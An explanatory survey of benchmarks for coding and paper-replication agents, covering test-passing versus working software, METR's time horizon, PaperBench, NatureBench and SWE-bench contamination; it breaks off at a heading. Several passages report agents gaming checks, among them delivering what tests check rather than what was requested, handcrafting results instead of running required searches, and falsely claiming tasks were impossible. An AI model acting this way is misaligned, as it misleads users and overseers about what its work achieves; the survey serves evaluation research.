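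According to the paper's subtitle, coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested", but the results for individual runs are more mixed. Four of Claude's six runs with tests available produced a working library and a perfect score, including all three with the warning. The only GPT-5.5 run that avoided the problem was one in which the agent never ran the tests, and its library was real but incomplete. The study covers one component and two models in one coding tool, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere.

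The scores also help explain why Opus 4.7 did so much better on MirrorCode, where it could see most of the tests, than on ProgramBench. No agent without tests passed more than 189 of the 222 tests, while every agent that ran them passed at least 221. The agents with tests also got a ready-made display of the original component, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. But the experiment kept the task and the models the same, which a comparison of two benchmarks can't do.

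### From most of the tests to a working product

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its program can pass nearly every test and still be unusable. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that Replit uses to choose its models. Replit's customers build software by describing it to an agent. In the benchmark, agents build 17 web products, modelled on widely used software, through 241 successive feature requests. A second agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans. A build passes only if it passes every plan for that product.

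The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Much of this difference arises because one failed plan is enough to fail a build, as with ProgramBench's strict pass mark. Each product has 32 plans on average, and a build with an independent 98% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 52% of the time. So the difference doesn't suggest that the agents gamed the tests.

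On the eight products that Replit has made public, the share of first attempts that produced a fully working product rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family, and the cost of a build fell by more than half. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced a fully working product.

Results from Google's *Android Bench 2.0* show the same pattern. Some of its tasks are close to reproduction because they require an agent to convert an existing phone app to Android's own tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged an 80.9% completion rate but passed only 40% of its runs. When converting a habit-tracking app, it averaged 21% and passed none of five runs.

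Software also has to accommodate later changes. Evaluators stop once they have scored a rebuilt program, so they don't learn how hard it would be to add a command to an agent's version of gotree. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages, with the tests hidden throughout. After the first stage of each problem, the agent had to build on its own earlier code. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other programming languages and more complicated searches, and an agent that built the first version around Python has to rewrite much of it.

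No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is severe because tests from earlier stages still count, and one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all of a stage's new tests 28.1% of the time, and all the tests of explicitly specified behaviour 66.8% of the time.

The code also tended to get worse. Orlanski and colleagues weighted each function (a named block of code) by C × √L, where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. They then measured the share of each program's total weight in functions with C above 10, which are hard to change safely. This share grew in 77% of runs and was about twice as high as in 473 open-source Python projects. Telling agents to write cleaner code lowered the share at the start but did not slow its growth. By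 a second measure, the agents' code had 2.3 times as much redundancy as the open-source projects, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers based the measure's rules partly on wasteful habits they had seen in agents' code.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Current agents would probably pass more of the stages, given how quickly the ViBench 2.0 scores rose. It is harder to guess whether their code would also be easier to extend, since a model can improve at passing tests without improving at that.

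### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of how much agents can do alone, also relies on automatic scoring. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a suite of 170 tasks, which METR later expanded to 228. Most of the tasks involve software, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR turns results on these tasks into a single number.

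METR first timed software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the AI's probability of completing it. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If time is measured in minutes, an AI with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. Its success rate is about 27% on tasks that take people twice that long, and 80% on tasks that take them about 24 minutes.

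The horizon describes how much human labour an AI can replace, however long the AI itself takes. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended, a mistake that one of the measure's main authors corrected in January, writing for METR (2026). When an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, while the fitted curve implies about 60%, according to Nguyen and Fithian. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore tends to succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each.

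METR also examined whether progress depended on the tasks being tidy. It rated them for "messiness", which includes features of real work such as irreversible mistakes and limited resources. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, as the original paper is now called, time horizons doubled at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. This is good evidence that agents aren't improving only at tidy work, but they can improve at the same rate on both and still be worse at messy work. If an AI's time horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of its horizon on tidy ones and both keep doubling at the same rate, it will remain a quarter.

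All the tasks, including the messier ones, were scored automatically. METR lists this among five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. So comparing tasks within the suite can't show how agents do when no program can score the result.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the shape of METR's curve. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Using a more flexible curve, they found that this is roughly right for most lengths but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks get hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results left out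 of the fitting better than the standard ones did on all 12 measures. METR's researchers had tried flexible curves earlier and seen no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR had fitted a separate curve for each AI.

The correction mainly affects AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which today's leading models passed long ago, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for anyone who extends the measure beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, because difficulty may rise faster or more slowly after that. They also assume that METR's tasks represent real work, so their analysis does not address what automatic scoring misses.

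### Code that passes tests and fails review

METR has studied what automated tests miss by having people review code that agents wrote for existing projects. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

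The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken. So the agent had done a good part of the work, even though none of the 15 met a reviewer's standard. The agent's time horizon on METR's suite was about an hour. It would be shorter if success meant code that a project could accept unchanged, but the sample is too small to tell by how much. A researcher at METR warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

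In a larger study that followed in March, METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Some had untidy code, while others broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

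Human review is also an imperfect standard. The maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

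METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers normally get comments and revise their code. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference could be much smaller for current models. Scores under human review may also have been improving more slowly than test scores, but the weak evidence for this largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

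### Tests and users in ordinary software work

Programmers often have tests too, so giving tests to an agent is not always an artificial advantage. Large, mature projects like the two in METR's 2025 study depend on thorough testing. An agent that fixes a bug in an established project, or moves the project to another language, will usually have something to check its work against. A benchmark that removed the tests would understate how well the agent could do such jobs.

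Much other code has few tests, as METR also notes, but projects that rely heavily on agents can have them too. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined 335 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whose owners described them as "vibe-coded", meaning they told an AI what they wanted and let it write the code. In the projects that had tests, one in four recorded changes altered test files, so work on the tests continued after they were first added.

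Users of real software also notice faults that the tests miss. If a product passes 31 of its 32 test plans, the first customer to find the remaining fault can report it, and the agent may fix it in minutes. Similarly, a maintainer's comments could make many of the rejected patches acceptable. This makes agents more useful than their one-attempt scores suggest, but in these cases people do part of the checking, so the agent is not working alone.

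An established project's tests also contain years of decisions about what the software should do. Evaluators can get the equivalent for a reproduction task by running the original program. A new project has no existing tests or original program, so an agent working alone would have to decide what to test and write the tests itself. The six runs without supplied tests in the study by Ma and colleagues give limited evidence of how well agents do this. The agents each wrote between one and 11 files of tests, all for separate pieces of code, and their libraries still failed 33 to 74 of the study's 222 tests. Only one agent considered trying out the table in a browser, as a user would, but it decided the tests it had already written were enough.

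## Replicating a published paper

An agent rebuilding a program can run the original to settle any doubt about how it behaves, but an agent replicating a published paper often has only the text, which leaves out details that the researchers found obvious or had no room for. What evaluators provide ranges from the researchers' own code and data along with the paper to only the problem and the score to reach, with the paper withheld. The agent has to redo more of the researchers' thinking when it is given less.

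### With the researchers' code or data

The least demanding task is to run code that already works. CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 such tasks from 90 papers in computer science, biology and social science. The agent gets the paper, the code and the data (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, *ReplicatorBench*, 2026). The researchers have already done all the science, and the agent has to install the right software, work out which scripts to run and find the answer in the output. The best agents now score so close to the maximum on CORE-Bench that accuracy no longer separates them.

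Without the code, the agent has to turn a description of a method into a program. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, tested this on 20 astrophysics papers, which they and the papers' authors divided into 111 tasks. The agent gets the data, the paper with its key numbers masked, and instructions for each task. It passes if its numbers match the published ones within a set tolerance. An easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria. One of the hardest is to write a program that calculates gravitational forces in a simulated universe, and then measure its error. Its instructions lay out the calculation step by step, so the agent has to understand the method but not choose it.

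Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 22%. Counting only its best attempts raises this to 39%, so it could do many tasks that it usually failed. Agents had six hours, but half of Sonnet 4.5's runs ended within 40 minutes, and half of o4-mini's (an OpenAI model) ended within two minutes. As on ProgramBench, agents often stopped too soon, here wrongly claiming that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible.

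Agents in a replication task can normally assume that the finding is true, but those tested by Nguyen and colleagues could not. Their 39 claims come from SCORE, a US government programme in which teams of researchers tested published social-science claims on new data. Twenty claims met the teams' criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not. The agent has to plan a test, run it on the new data and decide whether the claim holds up. Nguyen and colleagues mark its work at 3,128 checkpoints, but its agreement with the human team's conclusion is a more informative measure. GPT-5 agreed with the teams on 30 of the 39 claims. GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, about as many as expected from random guessing.

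In these main results, the agent also had human-written code for the analysis. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the code from GPT-5, its plans improved because it spent longer exploring the data, but its conclusions matched the human ones less closely. Even with the code, GPT-5 earned 95% of the marks for running the analysis but reached the right conclusion only 77% of the time.

Agents were worst at finding suitable data. Of the 19 studies whose data was available online, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 and all the sources for three. The missed sources didn't affect its conclusions, because the evaluators supplied the right data for the later stages. Most replication benchmarks don't require agents to search for data.

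### PaperBench and partial credit

In PaperBench, the agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web but may not use the authors' code, so it has to write its own, fill in whatever the paper omits and guess which experiments matter most.

Starace and colleagues organise the marking scheme for each paper as a tree. At the top is the replication as a whole. Below it are the paper's main contributions, which divide into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. Every requirement higher up gets the weighted average of the ones directly below it:

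S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here s is the score of each part and w is its weight, which reflects its importance to the paper and not its difficulty. Some leaves ask whether the agent has written the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Suppose a paper has two experiments, the first of which counts twice as much as the second:

| | Weight | Code is right (weight 1) | Code ran (weight 1) | Result matches (weight 2) | Score |
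|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Second experiment | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 25% |

The overall score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 3, or about 42%, although the agent hasn't reproduced either result. Starace and colleagues deliberately give credit for unfinished work so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, so a PaperBench score of 42% doesn't mean 42% of the findings replicated.

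The model judge marks each leaf separately, after reading the paper and the ten submission files it ranks as most relevant. Starace and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts using F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.83, and random marking scored 0.49. Random mistakes partly cancel out across a tree with hundreds of leaves, but a judge that consistently marked too high would inflate every score.

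Before grading, the evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine for up to 12 hours. In the first experiments, the agents' code ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, so most submissions are very unlikely to have repeated the research at close to its original scale.

Those first results, from April 2025, are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. The tracker LLM Stats now lists a score of 63.5% on Starace and colleagues' benchmark for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It is unclear from the listing whether this score is for the full benchmark or for Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code without running it and produces much higher scores. A line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's results would convert 63.5% on Code-Dev to about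 34% on the full benchmark, though the relationship was loose (r = 0.48).

A newer benchmark, UniPat AI's PaperBenchX, measures how often agents replicate a paper completely. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully replicated 13 of the 93 papers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's article *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). This is consistent with the higher PaperBench scores, since the attempt in the table above would earn 42% on PaperBench but wouldn't count as a complete replication.

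An agent can match a paper's result without replicating the work soundly. As 量子位 points out, it can reach the published number with the wrong physical model or a simulation it stopped too early. Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof, but most sciences have no equivalent.

### Replica and the age of papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks called Replica. Its 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science, published between 1990 and 2026. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to recreate the figure by running the experiment. It has internet access, 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a powerful AI processor. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent often has to design a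 smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. PaperBench doesn't limit computing power, so its agents face this problem less often.

A model judge compares the new figure with the original and checks whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated. Experts don't agree closely on what makes a good replication. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0, agreement between two experts ranking the same attempts averaged 0.30, and agreement between the judge and the experts averaged 0.19. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most.

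Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest general-purpose model, ahead of GPT-5.5, but neither came close to the maximum score. Falck and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Faraday, on Replica's machine-learning tasks, with GPT-5.5 writing its code. Faraday beat both larger models on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the science tasks, which it had not trained on. Since GPT-5.5 wrote much of the code either way, Faraday's advantage probably came from deciding what to run and noticing when something had gone wrong. However, the judge's scores may overstate Faraday's performance, because Faraday was trained to score well with that judge.

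Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contains less about recent papers, and because recent experiments tend to need more computing power, which makes it harder to design a good small version.

The data can't separate these explanations because both factors change with a paper's age. A neural-network paper from 2002 has had two decades of textbooks, tutorials and reimplementations, and its experiments may fit into an hour on a modern processor. A language-model paper from 2025 has neither advantage. Subject matter also changes with age, as papers on language models were the hardest and papers on classical machine learning the easiest, and the two tend to come from different periods. The agents had the same 60 minutes for every paper, so the main results don't show how much they would have gained from more computing power.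 Falck and colleagues did give agents more time and hardware on eight papers, but they used the results to compare Faraday with Claude, not a large budget with a small one.

An experiment could separate the effects of familiarity and computing power by giving the same agent the same papers with different computing budgets, or by comparing papers from before and after the model's training cutoff that need similar amounts of computing power. If familiarity is the main cause, agents' results on older papers overstate what they can do with unfamiliar work. If computing power is the main cause, their results on newer papers understate what they could do with a realistic computing budget.

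### The published score without the method

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) withholds the original paper from the agent. Its 90 tasks come from papers in Nature-family journals that each reported the best performance yet on a scientific prediction or modelling problem. The agent gets the problem and the data but nothing about the published method. It has four hours, no web search and usually one graphics processor. It can submit answers repeatedly and see how far each falls short of the published score. GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions on one task about predicting the function of DNA sequences.

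To compare different kinds of problem, Wang and colleagues calculate a relative gap:

g = (agent's score − published score) / published score

The gap is the agent's score minus the published score, divided by the published score, so an agent that gets 0.88 where the paper got 0.80 has a gap of 0.1. The sign is reversed when lower scores are better. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published score on 47.8% of the tasks and had a gap above 0.1 on 17.8%.

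The 17.8% is a harsh measure of whether agents can improve on published work. Many scientific metrics can't exceed 1, so no agent can beat a published score above about 0.91 on them by the required margin. In one task, the published method predicts the products of chemical reactions with 90.8% accuracy, so an agent would need more than 99.8% to count as clearly better.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents succeed mainly through "methodological translation", turning a scientific question into a standard prediction problem and then tuning a model. They found this in 45.5% of the successful runs and contrast it with "genuine scientific invention". But they also classify most of the 90 source papers as adapting established methods to new settings. It is therefore fairer to the agents to compare them with the published scores than with invention.

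The agents chose their own methods, but the evaluators had already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. The agents could also tell from the published score that a better answer existed whenever theirs fell short. The most common causes of failure were a poor choice of method (45.1%) and too little time or computing power (24.4%). Agents rarely failed because they misunderstood the task.

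Newer agents have done well on a similar test. Faisal's *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley removed the code for the main contribution of 48 computer-science papers and asked agents to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers, in runs of up to five hours without internet access. The agents still had the rest of each paper's code, which would have shown them where the missing part fitted and what it had to do.

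| | What the agent gets | What it has to supply | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Paper, code and data | A working installation and a correct reading of the output | Near the maximum |
| ReplicationBench | Paper, data and detailed instructions | The code | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| ReplicatorBench | Paper, new data and usually code | A plan and a verdict on the claim | 77% of verdicts correct (GPT-5) |
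| PaperBench | Paper and clarifications | The code, missing details and priorities | 21% in April 2025; 63.5% listed since |
| NatureBench | Problem, data and published score | The method | Published score matched on 47.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Agents don't consistently score lower when evaluators give them less material. One agent matched nearly half the published results on NatureBench without seeing any of the papers, while a different agent scored 22% on ReplicationBench when given the papers. The benchmarks also differ in subject, models, budgets and grading, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much providing a paper or code helps. Measuring that takes an experiment that varies only the paper or only the code.

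### What a description of the answer is worth

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment of this kind. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each new record came with its code, so the researchers could make 19 tasks in which an agent starts from one record and tries to reach the next.

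In some runs the agent got no help. In others it got one or more descriptions of the change that had produced the next record. These were pseudocode (an outline of the code in near-programming language), an explanation in plain text, or a miniature research paper. The researchers measured how much of the human improvement the agent recovered:

recovered share = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

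If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half. These are the averages for o3-mini, generally the best of the four models, across five ways of organising its search:

| Description of the improvement | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Plain text | 16–26% |
| Miniature paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

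The best descriptions at least doubled what o3-mini achieved, but it still reproduced less than half of the improvement when told exactly what to change. The miniature paper, which is closest to what an agent gets in a replication task, helped little or not at all. Knowing the idea seems to have helped o3-mini much less than knowing how to program it.

The other models' results make this harder to generalise. DeepSeek-R1 usually did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced errors, but it recovered up to 41% with all three descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro never recovered more than 26%. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that time. Models that program better might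 get far more from the miniature paper, or they might need it less.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues also had o3-mini attempt successive records by building on its own code instead of the human competitors' code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third, even when given every description. In the main tasks, each new attempt started from a working human record, which original research doesn't provide, so the agent's earlier mistakes didn't carry over.

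In NatureBench, two models did worse when they were given the source papers, which seems to contradict the value of descriptions. While checking the tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the papers and told it to follow the papers' methods. It came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks, compared with 41 without the papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21 tasks with the papers and 29 without.

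The papers probably didn't make the agents less capable. The instructions had also changed, and an agent that has to reproduce a particular method can't switch to a simpler one that works just as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to heavier training and more complicated software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to produce any result on 29 tasks when it had the papers, compared with one task when it didn't. So replicating a method can be harder than solving the same problem freely, at least when time is short and a program scores every attempt. A replication score then understates what the agent could achieve with a method it chose itself.

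### What a paper gives away

Evaluators can mask a paper's numbers and figures, but the paper still shows that somebody found the question worth asking. PaperBench uses papers that a leading machine-learning conference selected for special presentation. NatureBench filtered about 5,500 articles down to 90 tasks, keeping only work with a clear score and public data. An agent can succeed at these tasks without having to recognise a good question among many poor ones.

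A paper also shows that its method works, or at least that it worked in the original experiments. In original research, a disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong, that the code has a bug or that the experiment was too small. An agent replicating a successful paper can nearly always rule out a wrong idea and keep looking for a mistake. Replica includes a figure from a 2002 paper in which neural networks learn to produce precisely timed signals. When two agents tried to reproduce it, their networks failed to learn at first. Both agents kept going because the paper had reported success. If the question had been new, the failure might have been the correct finding.

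Knowing the result also allows an agent to work backwards from it. In that example, Faraday found a training procedure that worked, while GPT-5.5 on its own nudged the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a version that showed it. Another figure, from a paper about a program that repeatedly improves itself, tests whether the improvements are useful elsewhere. Faraday ran the search for improvements. The other agent skipped that search, which the experiment was about, and wrote an "improved" program by hand. Falck and colleagues looked for examples where Faraday had done much better, so these cases don't show how common the shortcuts are.

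Finally, papers leave out most of the failed attempts. The speedrun's list of records contains the changes that made training faster, but not the ones people tried and dropped. An agent that follows a paper avoids these dead ends without having to discover them. As with gotree, the time an expert needs to make a copy doesn't include that exploration.

Of these benchmarks, only ReplicatorBench leaves agents unsure whether the finding is true, and it still gives them the claim and, for the later stages, the data. The speedrun experiment measures how much a description of the method helps agents. Neither measures how much agents gain from being given a good question or from avoiding other people's failed attempts.

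### Replication as a part of research

Researchers have to turn ideas into working experiments whether or not the ideas are new. Zhao, Magka and colleagues argue that an agent that could do this reliably would let people test new ideas much faster, whether a person or an AI came up with them. Ye and colleagues expect faithful replication to predict how reliable an agent will be as a research assistant. Replication is also useful in itself, since many published findings have never been independently checked.

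Falck and colleagues go further and call replication a stepping stone to innovation. Papers leave gaps, and an agent that fills them sensibly is already making some of the decisions that original research requires. To test this, they had a model invent 20 variations on existing tasks, changing either the dataset or the claim. Their judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. This suggests Faraday's training helped it with more than the original figures. But the variations still came with a claim to test, and Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge against human opinion on invented tasks.

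The benchmarks' creators are mostly careful in describing what they measured. Ye and colleagues write that ReplicationBench doesn't measure whether agents can design research projects or pursue open-ended directions. Zhao, Magka and colleagues call the skills in their benchmark "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable research agent. They suggest that harder tests should require the agent to define its own measures of progress.

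The ability to replicate papers does seem "not sufficient" for discovery, but "necessary" is doubtful if it means that an agent must be able to replicate papers before it can discover anything. On NatureBench, agents reached published scores more often with their own methods than with the papers' methods. 量子位 contrasts GPT-6 Astra's 13 complete replications out of 93 with another OpenAI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. Replicating a paper takes many separate steps, any of which can fail, and much of the work is guessing what the paper leaves out. A mathematical problem can be stated completely even if it is far harder to solve.

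## When the model has seen or can find the answer

An agent that rebuilds a program or replicates a paper may use the existing answer instead of working out missing details by experiment or guesswork. It can do this in three ways. The model may reproduce the original text from memory. It may remember how the original works and express the same logic in new code, with different names and layout. Or the agent may look up the answer during the test, on the internet or in files that the evaluators forgot to remove. Comparing the agent's code with the original can expose copied text but often misses recalled logic. Cutting off internet access prevents most lookups but doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

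General knowledge doesn't distort a score in the same way. Experienced engineers know how search tools usually work before they write one, and that knowledge helps them with the next tool too. A score misleads when it depends on remembering one particular program or paper. Even with most checks for memorization, it is hard to tell whether a model remembers a program or just knows many like it.

### How much recall could inflate a score

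Suppose a model solves a share r of a benchmark's tasks purely by recall, and passes the other tasks at a rate p by working them out. Then:

observed pass rate = r + (1 − r)p

Rearranging this gives the pass rate without recall:

p = (observed pass rate − r) / (1 − r)

Epoch AI reported a 56% solve rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on MirrorCode. If the model had solved 10% of the tasks by recall, its solve rate on the remaining tasks, p, would be (0.56 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 51%. If it had solved 30% by recall, p would be about 37%. Both recall rates are hypothetical.

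The formula assumes that a remembered answer always passes, that the model either remembers a whole solution or gets no help from memory, and that the remembered tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest. The last assumption matters a lot because a model is most likely to remember well-known programs. Some of these may be simple enough that the agent would have rebuilt them anyway, while others may be so large that it would have failed. The table shows what the 56% would fall to if the model remembered none of the answers.

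| Share of tasks solved by recall (illustrative) | Agent would have failed all of them otherwise | They are as hard as the other tasks | Agent would have passed all of them anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| 30% | 26% | 37% | 56% |

Partial memory is probably more common than complete recall. A model that remembers how a program organises its data, but not the code, still has to write and debug everything, though it will make fewer mistakes. The formula includes this help in p, so even a corrected score can overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar program.

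### Recalled bug fixes

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for recall by withholding information that a model should need to solve tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 based on reported bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent can normally search the project's files for the cause of a bug. In this experiment, the models saw only the bug report and the project's name, and had to name a file that the human developers changed to fix the bug. OpenAI's o3 did so for 76% of the tasks, and for 70% of those whose reports didn't mention the file.

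That doesn't prove o3 remembered the fixes, because someone who knows a project well can often guess which file handles a given feature. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other SWE-bench tasks, newer bug reports from the same 12 projects, and reports from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

They also deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again, using only the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appeared in the original. Even unrelated code shares some sequences, so this measure too is informative only as a comparison.

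| Source of the tasks | o3 names the right file (reports that don't mention it) | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the original code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer reports, same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 13.9% |

Both measures fall in the same order. The drop on newer reports is more informative because those reports come from the same projects. If the model had benefited only from familiarity with the projects, it should have done about as well on the newer reports.

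The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how much recall would explain the drop. If o3's 50% on newer reports is its rate without recall, then its 70% on SWE-bench Verified implies an r of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 40%. But people chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which would make the right file easier to guess. The other SWE-bench tasks give an r of 26%. Both figures are for how often o3 could name a file from memory, which is only a small part of fixing a bug. An agent with access to the project could usually find the file by searching, so remembering it would save time more than raise the score.

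In a third test, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before the changed lines and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. They had no comparison with other projects for this test, and some fixes change only a line or two, which a good programmer might write without having seen them. The rise from one Claude model to the next could therefore reflect better programming as well as more memorization.

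### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and used it to track its models' ability to do software engineering on their own. In February 2026, the company announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to stop too.

One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. Some tests required details of the human fix that the bug report didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for extra changes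 the developers had made at the same time.

These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a model scoring 80.9% would have almost no room to improve.

The other reason was contamination, which can let a model pass a faulty test. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. The Django detail it recalled was in the project's release notes, so comparing its code with the original fix might not have revealed where the idea came from.

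OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a bug in Django's login code when given part of a one-sentence description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from code that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix from only the task's ID.

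GPT-5 was given the correct fixes, so it could have revealed answers during the questioning, although a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The questioning shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions. It doesn't show how often an agent uses such memories without being prompted to recall them, and OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks the models remembered. Its announcement therefore gives no value of r for the mixture formula.

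OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Faulty tests lower the scores of agents that solve tasks honestly and contamination raises the scores of agents that remember the solutions, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

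### Guessing a result without computing it

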